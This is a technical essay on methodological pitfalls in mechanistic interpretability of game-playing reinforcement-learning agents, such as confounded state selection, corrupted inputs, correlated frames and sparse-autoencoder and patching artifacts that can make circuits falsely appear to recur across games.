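*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) studied how a different type of agent stores information and acts on it later. DreamerV3 is a model-based agent that learns to predict its environment and then improves its policy on imagined experience.

Sobotka extracted the relevant circuits with a differentiable method that produces a binary mask, like the one Liu and colleagues used for their underwater agent. The smallest circuits kept full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters. Sobotka also used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

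If these circuits are representative, their small size could not explain substantial overlap between the circuits for two environments, although a generic core still could. Two random masks that each keep 0.16% of a network would share almost nothing.

But a small sufficient circuit isn't necessarily the one the agent normally uses. Sobotka found that the masks could improve undertrained versions of the agent, so choosing which weights to keep can itself improve performance, much as training does. Fitting a separate mask in Maze and in Heist might therefore create a good circuit for each game, and the two circuits could differ even if the intact agent used one mechanism for both. A researcher could test for this by ablating each small circuit in the intact agent and checking whether the behaviour suffers.

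### Circuits that change from step to step

In all these agents, a component can matter at one moment and not at another. In Sokoban, for example, two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The agent's long-term channels then hold the later push, while its channels for immediate moves hold the earlier one and block the later one. After the agent makes the first push, this blocking stops and the later push moves into the channels for immediate moves. Ablating the long-term channels would be harmful before this transfer but might do little after it.

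Levels also differ in how long the agent needs to form its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster while it was walking. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared, so it had apparently been using them to gain time. If an experimenter patches activity at the fifth step of every level, they may take a finished plan from an easy level and put it into a hard level where planning has barely begun. They could then mistake the result for a difference between circuits.

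*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) describes a method designed for this problem that combines two techniques. Windowed ablation removes a component only during a chosen stretch of time. The second technique approximates how a small change in activity at each step affects the next step, much as Hazelden's Green's operator does. Together they estimate which units influence which others at each moment, so a circuit becomes a series of connections that can strengthen and fade.

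The method recovered the right circuits with high precision on artificial tasks where the researchers already knew the mechanism. In recurrent networks built to resemble brain anatomy and trained on data from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research institute, it also revealed effects at particular times that methods without a time dimension missed. Those networks aren't game-playing agents, but the approach could make comparisons between levels fairer. A researcher could compare the same stage of a task, such as the moments just before the agent commits to a route, instead of the same numbered step.

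### One agent trained on several tasks

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* examines something closer to a change of game. Agents of the DreamerV3 family learned four grid-world tasks one after another: DoorKey, SimpleCrossing, LavaGap and MultiRoom. The tasks make different demands, such as using a key to get through a door in DoorKey and avoiding lava in LavaGap.

After the agents moved on to later tasks, they performed much worse on earlier ones, even though training continued to replay old experience. None of the three runs kept a score of at least 0.6 on all four tasks. Yet the world model, the part of the agent that predicts the environment, retained the rewards, values and dynamics of the old tasks. The loss seemed to be in the actor, the part that chooses actions.

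The researchers tested this by freezing the world model and trying to restore a lost skill using only imagined experience. Reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but training the actor to imitate the best of the agent's imagined episodes restored the skill each time. The world model must therefore have retained the information the actor needed to relearn the old task.

This suggests that whether circuits recur may differ between parts of an agent. A world model might work for several games while the actor's circuits for them interfere with one another. But the experiments don't show that the world model uses shared circuits. It could retain four tasks with one general mechanism for predicting movement or with four separate ones. The modules are also much larger than circuits, and the agent's weights changed between tasks.

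None of the agent experiments described here intervenes on the same circuit in one frozen agent as it plays two different games. None of them changes only a game's appearance, either, which would help to separate a circuit that depends on particular colours or shapes from one that depends on the rules. The table lists what did vary:

| Study | Part of the agent | What varied | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
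| Mini and colleagues | Eleven cheese channels | Walls and position of the cheese | Level |
| Later study of a Heist network | Channels shared by keys and gem | Type and position of the target | Level and target |
| Bush and colleagues | Plans read out by probes | Layout; in some examples, extra boxes or changing walls | Level, with a few changes close to the rules |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Plans read out by probes; the convolutional part of the network | Layout, number of boxes and size of the board | Level and size |
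| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Path channels and plan extension kernels | Layout and size of the board, up to 40×40 | Level and size |
| Sobotka | Small memory circuits | Amount of training | None of the four (level, size, appearance, rules) |
| *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* | World model and actor | Four tasks learned in sequence | Task and rules, with changing weights |

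## How the choice of states can produce a false recurrence

An experimenter who runs one frozen agent in two games has to choose which states to analyse, because nobody can test them all. A state is the situation in the game plus whatever the agent remembers. If the states chosen from the two games resemble each other, a circuit can seem to recur for that reason alone. The opposite error also happens. In one case, differences in word frequency made a single copying mechanism look like several.

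*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations in the field come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. An agent's inputs aren't fixed, because its actions help determine which states it reaches.

### The same screen and the same controls

When two games share an avatar, a screen layout or a set of actions, the layers that process the screen and select an action will recur even if the agent solves the games in unrelated ways.

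A network that researchers trained on CoinRun in 2020 shows how this can mislead. The game showed the agent's speed with two small squares in the corner of the screen. One feature responded strongly to coins, but also when the square for horizontal speed was white, which meant the agent was running right at full speed. In a second game with the same square and no coins, this "coin feature" would still be active whenever the agent ran right at full speed. The network also had three actions that did nothing in CoinRun, because the developers had added two buttons for use in other games.

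Many Atari games also display a score, so a researcher could find "the same" score-reading components in game after game and learn little about how the agent plays. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) studied saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. When the researchers froze, reset or randomised the score, or made it count down, the agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the score's salience hardly changed. So the agent was sensitive to the score in some way, but the maps couldn't show how.

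A researcher can test for this by changing how the environment looks but not its rules. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did so in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They trained agents with four algorithms. About 60% of the salience fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring the bricks made the DQN and QR-DQN agents fail almost completely at some points in training but barely affected the A2C and PPO agents. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

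Suppose a circuit recurs in Maze and Heist. If it stops working when Heist's colours change but the agent still plays well, the recurrence probably came from visual features the two games share. If the agent fails too, as the DQN agents did, the test provides little evidence about the circuit. Circuits for two unrelated behaviours on the same screen are again a useful baseline, because whatever they share can't be evidence of a shared route-finder.

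### Levels from the same program

Testing an agent on new levels can mislead, because levels from one program share its regularities. In CoinRun, the agent is always at the centre of the screen and the coin is always at the end of the level, so coins never appear in the left half of the screen. Long walls also mark the end of every level. In the researchers' toy example, the agent's estimate of its chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both rules give the same answer on every level the program generates, so comparing their answers on more levels cannot distinguish them.

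Maze and Heist use the same algorithm to lay out their walls, so this problem affects the central example. If the algorithm never produced loops, an agent that followed one wall would eventually reach every corridor in either game. A researcher might find the wall-following circuit in both games and mistake it for one that finds routes. Adding a few loops to the mazes would distinguish the two.

The CoinRun researchers also proposed a link between the variety of levels and what we can understand about a network. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network's features at one level of abstraction, such as objects or colours, usually become interpretable when the training levels vary enough at that level, and only then. They trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged whether eight features in each network made sense. These are averages over two training runs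 and both judges:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgments were very subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels each network had seen, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They described the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

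When judging a claim of recurrence, it helps to know what the program varied. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the features that handled these were much harder to understand. A circuit that works in 10,000 CoinRun levels has therefore been tested thoroughly on changes in layout but hardly at all on changes in colours or rules.

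To find out which of two regularities an agent uses, the experimenter has to break the link between them. Déletang and colleagues did this in their T-shaped corridor, where the floor type and the position of the reward always matched in agent A's training. The calculation shows why watching the agent isn't enough. Let T be the side the agent goes to, R the side with the reward and f the floor type. Then

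P(T = left | R = left) = Σ P(T = left | f, R = left) · P(f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ P(T = left | f, R = left) · P(f)

where each sum runs over the two floor types. The first line describes ordinary play, in which a reward on the left always comes with the floor that signals "left". The word "do" in the second line means that the experimenter places the reward there, so both floor types occur at their usual rates. An agent that follows only the floor goes left every time in the first case and about half the time in the second, which is close to what agent A did.

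The researchers then changed the floor independently of the reward. Agent A followed the floor about 99% of the time. Agent B, which had trained on every combination, went to each side about equally often. This second intervention showed that agent A was tracking the floor, whereas moving only the reward would have shown only that it wasn't tracking the reward.

Another of their experiments separated memory from position. A patch of floor at the start of a wide corridor indicated which way to turn at the end. A network with no memory still turned the right way about 98% of the time, because it walked along a different wall for each cue and so stored the answer in its position. When the experimenters pushed it to the opposite wall, it turned correctly in 10.7% of cases after one cue and 0.4% after the other. A network with memory still turned correctly in 99.6% of cases. A researcher who only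 watched an agent play two games with wide corridors could easily report a memory circuit in both, even if it had none.

Bigger games allow similar manipulations. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses confounded versions of 12 Atari games, some of which hide part of the screen, such as the minimap in ChopperCommand. But it trains new agents on the altered games, so testing which cue an existing agent uses would require hiding the minimap from that agent. This seems worth doing even for simple games, since *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) cites earlier findings that agents learn unintended shortcuts in Pong and across the standard collection of arcade games.

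### Keeping the states where the circuit works

Discarding failed episodes can remove the states where the circuit breaks down. Researchers often discard them because it seems reasonable to study how an agent performs a task only when it succeeds.

Déletang and colleagues trained an agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern part of a room. On levels like these it succeeded 96.5% of the time. When they varied the reward's position, its success rate was 98.6% in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. If a researcher placed the reward in each quarter equally often and kept only the successes, the north would account for 25% of the episodes run but only 9% of those kept, while the south would account for 41% of those kept. The circuit would appear to work throughout the room because the researcher had discarded every episode where it failed. Repeating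 this selection in a second room would produce a false recurrence.

The remedy is to choose the states before seeing the outcomes and to report each group separately. Failed episodes also help to test whether the circuit drives the behaviour, because if it does, its activity should help to predict which episodes fail.

Other filters are harder to notice. Beylier and colleagues kept only frames in which every object they were studying was present and no two overlapped, which made each object's salience easier to measure. But their list for Ms. Pac-Man included fruit, so the rule excluded every frame without fruit. It probably also excluded the moment when a ghost catches the player. Bush and colleagues designed their two-route Sokoban levels by hand. These levels are good for testing whether a plan controls the agent's route, but they don't show how often the same intervention would work on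 ordinary levels.

Researchers can also select the most striking states. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. They then tested a popular claim about Breakout, that agents learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the bricks. The tunnel was highly salient in one frame, but when they slid the same pattern of bricks sideways, it became less salient towards the left and more salient towards the right. The salience depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which a few well-chosen frames would have hidden. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a later study of a Minecraft agent, is more careful and uses saliency maps only as an additional check on hypotheses from other experiments.

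The CoinRun research has a similar problem. The researchers interpreted features by looking at the image patches where each was most active. They labelled one feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all of its example patches contained buzzsaws. According to a later comment, though, the feature is often active during play for platforms with no buzzsaw nearby. A feature that gives buzzsaws only a small extra weight can still have buzzsaws in all its strongest examples. If a second game also had buzzsaws, the strongest examples would match and the feature would seem to mean the same thing in both games, even if it mostly tracked platforms in one and something else in the other.

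The researchers had better evidence for a different buzzsaw feature, because they edited the network to ignore it. After the edit, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, and other failures barely changed. When the buzzsaws themselves were invisible, they caused failures in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways to detect them.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different patterns in different datasets. BERT is a language model, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents. For each neuron, the researchers looked at the ten sentences in each of four datasets that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set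 of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

Random directions in the network's activity produced convincing patterns about as often as neurons did (82% of the time for random directions and 80% for neurons), while random sets of sentences did so 14% of the time. The researchers attribute this mainly to each dataset occupying its own region of BERT's activity, and to similar sentences lying close together there. The sentences with the highest activation along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and have something in common.

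Most of these patterns were specific to particular datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. This held for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs within a single dataset, 7–11% in two datasets, and 1.9% in all four. The two datasets drawn from Wikipedia agreed most, though by a small margin, as we would expect if a shared source makes patterns recur. The 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions do seem to keep the same meaning across all four datasets.

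*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that promote one particular next word, using examples from at least two kinds of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is most active only in one kind of context. The equivalent precaution for an agent is to sample moments from the whole range of a feature's activity in each game and check whether random directions look equally meaningful.

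### Corrupting every input in the same way

Many methods find a circuit by comparing a normal input with a corrupted one. If the experimenter blacks out part of the screen in both Maze and Heist, some components may respond to the black patch itself. These components will recur in both games, even though they detect the patch and are not what the agent uses in normal play.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, provide the clearest evidence that the type of corruption matters. They compared five ways of making saliency maps, using agents for four Atari games. To test a map, they covered the whole screen and then uncovered it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. If the map was right, the agent's estimate of the value of its original action should have recovered quickly. They ran the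 test once with the screen covered in black and once with random noise. The table gives average scores for one method, which hides one patch of the screen at a time, and higher is better:

| | Pac-Man, black | Pac-Man, noise | Frostbite, black | Frostbite, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Map made with grey patches | Near random | 2.98 | Near random | 3.54 |
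| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

Scores varied a lot from state to state, but the map made with black patches did much better than a random map when the test used black and worse when the test used noise. Some methods blur the image to avoid this problem, but blurring didn't solve it. Huber and colleagues conclude that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of corruption. Someone who used only black patches would have found a consistent result in both games, and it would have disappeared with a different corruption.

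These experiments changed the screen and measured the output without looking for circuits, but the same precaution applies to circuit searches. A researcher can find the circuit with one corruption and test it with another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a related design for language models. It changes the intervention or the score used to choose a circuit and keeps the final test the same. A researcher can also corrupt an irrelevant part of the screen as a control. If the circuit responds just as strongly when the black patch covers a blank wall, it is probably detecting the patch.

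Avoiding artificial corruption is better still. Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring or masking pixels creates images the game would never produce, so the agent's response may be poor evidence of how it normally plays. They instead changed the state of the game and had the game draw the new screen. In Maze, this would mean moving the cheese rather than painting over it. Even then, one change can cause others, as when moving the player also changes its distance from everything else.

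### Ten thousand frames and 99 samples

An agent playing at many frames per second produces a lot of data, but most of it is repetitive. The walls, the target and the agent's plan barely change between successive frames, so error bars will be far too small if an experimenter treats the frames as independent.

A standard correction gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative:

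effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each episode, and r is the correlation of the measured quantity between two frames from the same episode. The correction assumes that separate episodes are independent. It includes the term (m − 1)r because each frame partly repeats the other m − 1 frames in its episode. Every frame counts in full if r is 0, and each episode counts as a single frame if r is 1.

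If an experiment has 20 episodes of 500 frames, and the correlation between frames in the same episode is r = 0.2, the effective sample size is 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.2), or about 99. The true standard error is then about ten times the one the experimenter would calculate by treating all 10,000 frames as independent. If patching a circuit changes the agent's action as predicted in 53% of frames, when chance is 50%, the difference is only 0.6 standard errors, although the experimenter would calculate six.

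Errors of this size can create a false recurrence. With these numbers, a circuit with no effect would pass the usual 5% significance test about 85% of the time. If the experimenter made the same mistake in two games, then about 36% of the time the circuit would appear to have a significant effect in the same direction in both games. With correct error bars, this would happen about once in 800 attempts.

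Recording longer episodes barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling their length to 1,000 frames leaves it just under 100, while doubling the number of episodes to 40 raises it to 198.

Atrey and colleagues' results contain a possible example. They recorded 1,000 frames from one episode of Amidar and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its salience. For one enemy the correlation was only −0.275, but its p-value was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹, which would normally rule out chance. When they moved the enemy themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028 and the p-value rose to 0.75. Dependence between frames could explain why the first p-value was so small, although the researchers don't test this. The intervention shows that the 1,000 frames gave much less certainty than their p-value implied, but it doesn't prove that distance has no effect, because the estimated slope was similar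 in both cases.

r is rarely the same for every pair of frames, because neighbouring frames are more alike than distant ones. The safest approach is to treat the episode as the unit, either by calculating one result per episode or by estimating the error from repeated resampling of whole episodes. Levels can depend on one another too. If the results for two versions of one design had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 levels that Bush and colleagues made from 25 designs would provide about as much information as 44 independent levels.

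## How the choice of features can produce a false recurrence

After choosing suitable states, a researcher still has to decide what to compare in them. Individual channels can be a poor choice because one channel may respond to several things, as channels in the Heist network responded to both keys and the gem. Many researchers therefore compare features instead, which they often find with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first one's activity. The autoencoder's training data, loss function and random starting weights all affect which features seem to recur.

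### How a sparse autoencoder describes an agent

The researcher runs the frozen agent, records the activity h of one layer at many moments, and trains the autoencoder on these recordings. An encoder turns each h into a long list of numbers, z, most of which are zero. Each number zⱼ is the strength of feature j at that moment, and each feature has a fixed direction dⱼ in the layer's activity. A decoder rebuilds the activity from these directions:

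ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training reduces the loss

L = |h − ĥ|² + β Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features so that only a few are active at once. A variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features at each moment. The full list of directions is called the dictionary.

*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent moves objects from a board into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which moves the game accepts. Each episode used one of two rules. Each rule assigned every shape to a bucket, and no shape had the same bucket under both rules. The agent saw the board and the results of up to eight earlier moves. It often began by following one rule and switched to the other if the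 game rejected its move.

The researchers recorded the activity just before the agent chose an object and a bucket, and looked for features that matched simple concepts, such as "circle" or "bucket 2". A feature's precision is how often the concept was present when the feature was active. Recall is how often at least one sufficiently precise feature was active when the concept was present. When the researchers required a precision of at least 80%, recall was 100% for the buckets and 79% for the shapes.

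The result for buckets is less impressive than it looks. When any of a bucket's features was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because the errors of the individual features added up. A third term in the loss also penalised the autoencoder for failing to predict the agent's action scores from z. Since the bucket is part of the action, this term favours features that track the bucket. The same loss would favour features such as "about to move left" in both Maze and Heist, whatever the agent was trying to reach.

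### One dictionary for two games

The simplest way to compare two games is to pool the recordings from both and train one dictionary on them. Feature 12 is then the same direction in both games, whereas separately trained dictionaries number their features arbitrarily. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, pooled activity in this way from a language model before and during reinforcement learning.

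But pooling can merge things that the agent keeps apart. Suppose the agent represents the cheese in Maze along one direction and the gem in Heist along another, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles.) A single feature halfway between them would capture

(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9

of the squared activity along each direction. If the dictionary has too few features to cover everything in both games, training may use one feature for both objects and save the other for something else. The researcher would then find the same "goal" feature in both games, even if later layers respond to the two directions differently.

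Comparisons between separately trained networks provide indirect evidence of a bias towards shared features. These comparisons often use crosscoders, as Shi and colleagues did. A crosscoder gives each feature one strength but a separate direction in each network. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both networks at once, so training favours it. They tested this on artificial activity built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one network. The crosscoders consistently learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones.

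Jiralerspong and Bricken then reserved part of the dictionary for each network. This recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts misclassified as exclusive. Reserving features for Maze and for Heist could therefore make a concept shared by both look exclusive to one.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) seems to show the bias in real networks. The paper compares two small language models, one of them a mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only some of the model's parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though the cosine between each feature's directions in the two models was near 0. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models shared. This may be right, but the cosines are weak evidence for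 it, because two networks trained from scratch can represent the same thing along unrelated directions. Cosines are more informative inside one frozen agent, where both directions belong to the same layer.

Crosscoders also need both networks to process matching inputs, so they can compare two agents on the same Maze screens but can't directly compare one agent's activity in Maze and Heist, where the screens differ. Some methods favor shared features even more directly. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one dictionary to take activity from any of several networks and reconstruct the activity of the others, so a feature that only one network has helps little with the reconstruction.

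Even a feature that two networks really share may matter in only one of them. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared circuits in pairs of large vision models that classify images. A few hundred shared features typically produced 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models, but hundreds of other features from the same shared dictionary belonged to only one model's circuit. Similarly, an agent could have the same feature in two games but rely on it in only one.

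### Separate dictionaries and their random seeds

Training a separate dictionary for each game avoids the pressure to merge features, but the researcher then has to match features between the two dictionaries. Some differences between the dictionaries will come from the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that researchers should give priority to consistent features, cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds shared as few as 30% of their features. They propose a score for measuring consistency. It pairs each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and then averages the similarity:

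consistency = average of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over the best one-to-one pairing

TopK autoencoders scored about 0.80 on activity from a language model. In an artificial test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK scored 0.97 against the true features and a standard autoencoder scored 0.63. Two unrelated random lists of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score roughly 0.6, because the pairing picks out the closest matches, so 0.63 is close to chance. Chance matches are much weaker in a language model's larger activity space, so the 0.80 is good evidence that TopK dictionaries can be fairly consistent.

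These scores suggest a baseline for recurrence. If two dictionaries trained on Maze with different seeds agree at 0.80, and a Maze dictionary agrees with a Heist dictionary at 0.78, changing the game has made little difference. Without the second Maze dictionary, a researcher might interpret the 0.22 shortfall from perfect agreement as evidence of separate mechanisms.

Consistent dictionaries can still miss most of what the agent uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real networks. All four types explained about 71% of the variation in activity, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered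 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

Comparing two separate dictionaries could overstate reuse, because both might capture the features that the games share and miss the rarer mechanisms that distinguish them. The most common features in a game-playing agent probably include walls, the avatar and the current move, which are present in both Maze and Heist. A mechanism that matters only when the agent is holding the last key is much rarer.

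### Random dictionaries that pass the usual tests

Researchers often defend a dictionary by showing that its features are easy to interpret and useful for changing the network's behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether partly random dictionaries would pass the same tests. In one baseline, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. In another, they fixed the encoder, which largely determines when each feature is active. In a third, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher. They trained these baselines on activity from real language models:

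| Test | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baselines aren't completely random, since each one learns some of its parts, and a cosine limit of 0.8 still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. But the results show that good scores on these tests don't establish that a dictionary has found the network's own features. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise found that random directions in BERT looked about as meaningful as its neurons. A researcher who claims that features recur in Maze and Heist should therefore repeat the whole comparison with a random dictionary. If as many "goal" features recur with the random dictionary, the count provides no evidence about the agent's circuits.

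Choosing the better dictionary by its test scores may not help either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard set of tests, including one that measures specificity. It removes the features most closely tied to a category, such as a profession, and checks whether this damages a classifier for that category more than classifiers for related ones. When Chanin removed 500 features, the scores fell as the autoencoders trained, which would imply that untrained autoencoders are better. Chanin also trained four similar autoencoders with three seeds each. On several tests, a different autoencoder scored highest with each seed. Someone who picked the highest-scoring dictionary separately for each game could be choosing mostly by luck, and the luck could differ between games.

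### Flagging the top features in three environments

Once researchers have a dictionary, they usually rank its features in each environment and keep the highest-scoring ones. Suppose a dictionary has 5,000 features and the researcher flags the top 250 in each of three environments. If the flags are independent and every feature is equally likely to get one, each feature has a 5% chance per environment. The expected number flagged in all three is

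5,000 × 0.05³ = 0.6.

Now suppose 50 features are flagged in all three environments. This is 80 times the expected number, and a standard significance test would rule out chance. But suppose that 400 of the features are active almost all the time, because they track things like walls and the avatar, and that they score highly for this reason alone. If each has a 50% chance of being flagged in each environment, the expected number flagged in all three is

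400 × 0.5³ = 50.

These features would take about 200 of the 250 places in each environment. The remaining 50 places would go to some of the other 4,600 features, almost none of which would be flagged three times. So the always-active features explain all 50 recurrences without any shared mechanism for reaching the goal.

Unused features cause a similar problem. DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained TopK autoencoders on 24 agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. About 70–85% of the 2,048 features were dead, meaning that they were never active in the games sampled. If 4,000 of the 5,000 features in the example were dead, the researcher would really be flagging 250 out of 1,000:

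| Assumption | Features that could plausibly be flagged | Chance per environment | Expected in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features are equally likely | 5,000 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 4,000 features are dead | 1,000 | 25% | 16 |
| 400 features are always active | Mainly those 400 | 50% | 50 |

A better baseline sorts features by how often they are active and shuffles the flags only among features with similar rates. In the example with 400 always-active features, it would predict about 50 recurrences, so only a number well above 50 would suggest that something else recurs. It also helps to rank features by how much damage their removal does instead of by their activity, but the generic core would still rank highly.

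### Two features called "goal"

Researchers usually name a feature after the moments when it is most active. Suppose a feature in Maze is active near the cheese and one in Heist is active near the gem, and the researcher calls both "goal". The shared name hides any difference in what the features do, and the Maze feature might steer the agent while the Heist feature might only record where the gem is as the agent fetches a key.

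Several labels can fit the same feature. One of Tan and colleagues' features was active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, and these moves succeeded about half the time. The feature could represent a shape, a bucket, an opening move or a guess about the rule. The researchers interpret it as part of a strategy for testing one rule. This fits the behaviour, but separating the possibilities would require an intervention, such as activating the feature later in an episode, after the agent has found the rule.

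Intervening on features doesn't guarantee that they are labeled correctly, though. Du and colleagues found features that reinforcement learning had strengthened in a language model, then activated them in the original model. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the fully trained model's 17.5%. But this score counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. The share of answers in that format rose from 9.2% to 60.0%, while accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. Calling these "reasoning" features would therefore be misleading, because they mostly helped the model present answers it could already find.

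Two features can also point in similar directions and have different effects. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that store facts between conversations. They found one direction that distinguished prompts with a stored memory from prompts without one, and another that did the same for facts supplied as ordinary text. Both could be called "use the supplied fact", and the cosine similarity between them was 0.736. A single feature halfway between them would capture about 87% of the squared activity along each.

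The researchers then added each direction to the model's activity in prompts where the supplied fact was wrong. They measured how far this shifted the model towards the supplied answer, on a logarithmic scale:

| Direction added | Prompts with a stored memory | Prompts with ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| From stored memories | −2.30 | +1.02 |
| From ordinary text | −0.02 | +0.32 |

The memory direction had a large effect in one setting and the opposite effect in the other, while the text direction had little effect in either. The exact numbers may not be reliable, because in another of the paper's experiments on a model of the same size, adding a memory direction at the same strength shifted the answer by only +0.10.

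### When patching a feature misleads

Activation patching seems to avoid these problems because it tests what a feature does. But when a researcher patches one direction instead of a whole component, the test can create an effect that doesn't occur in normal play. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose a layer has two directions, u and w. Activity along u is 1 when the goal is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but no later layer uses it. Activity along w is always 0 in normal play, but making it positive would turn the agent left, and making it negative would turn the agent right. The agent chooses its turn using other parts of the network.

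A researcher who searches for a single direction that controls the turn may find the diagonal halfway between u and w. Patching it works like this:

1. On a level with the goal on the left, the activity (u, w) is (1, 0).
2. On a level with the goal on the right, it is (−1, 0).
3. The researcher takes the second level's value along the diagonal and puts it into the first level, leaving everything at right angles to the diagonal unchanged. This subtracts 1 from both u and w, so the activity becomes (0, −1).

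Now w is negative, so the agent turns right. The information came from u and the effect came from w, and the two are unconnected in normal play, so the patch misleadingly suggests that the diagonal carries the goal's position to the decision. Patching the whole layer instead would make the activity (−1, 0), and the agent would still turn left. Comparing the two patches is therefore a useful check.

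Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in language models that were completing sentences with names and recalling facts. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion was too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count. They also argued that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

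The reply makes it harder to say how often the illusion occurs, but the example's arithmetic still holds. An unused direction like w could exist in both Maze and Heist, so a researcher who searched for a controlling direction in each game might find a "shared goal circuit" that the agent doesn't use in either one.

The problem becomes much worse if researchers can use any function as the alignment map, which matches a network to an algorithm. For example, the map might translate a layer's activity into "the goal is at square 12". The researcher changes 12 to 30, translates the result back into activity, and checks whether the agent heads for square 30. Most researchers use linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the activity but can't do complicated calculations.

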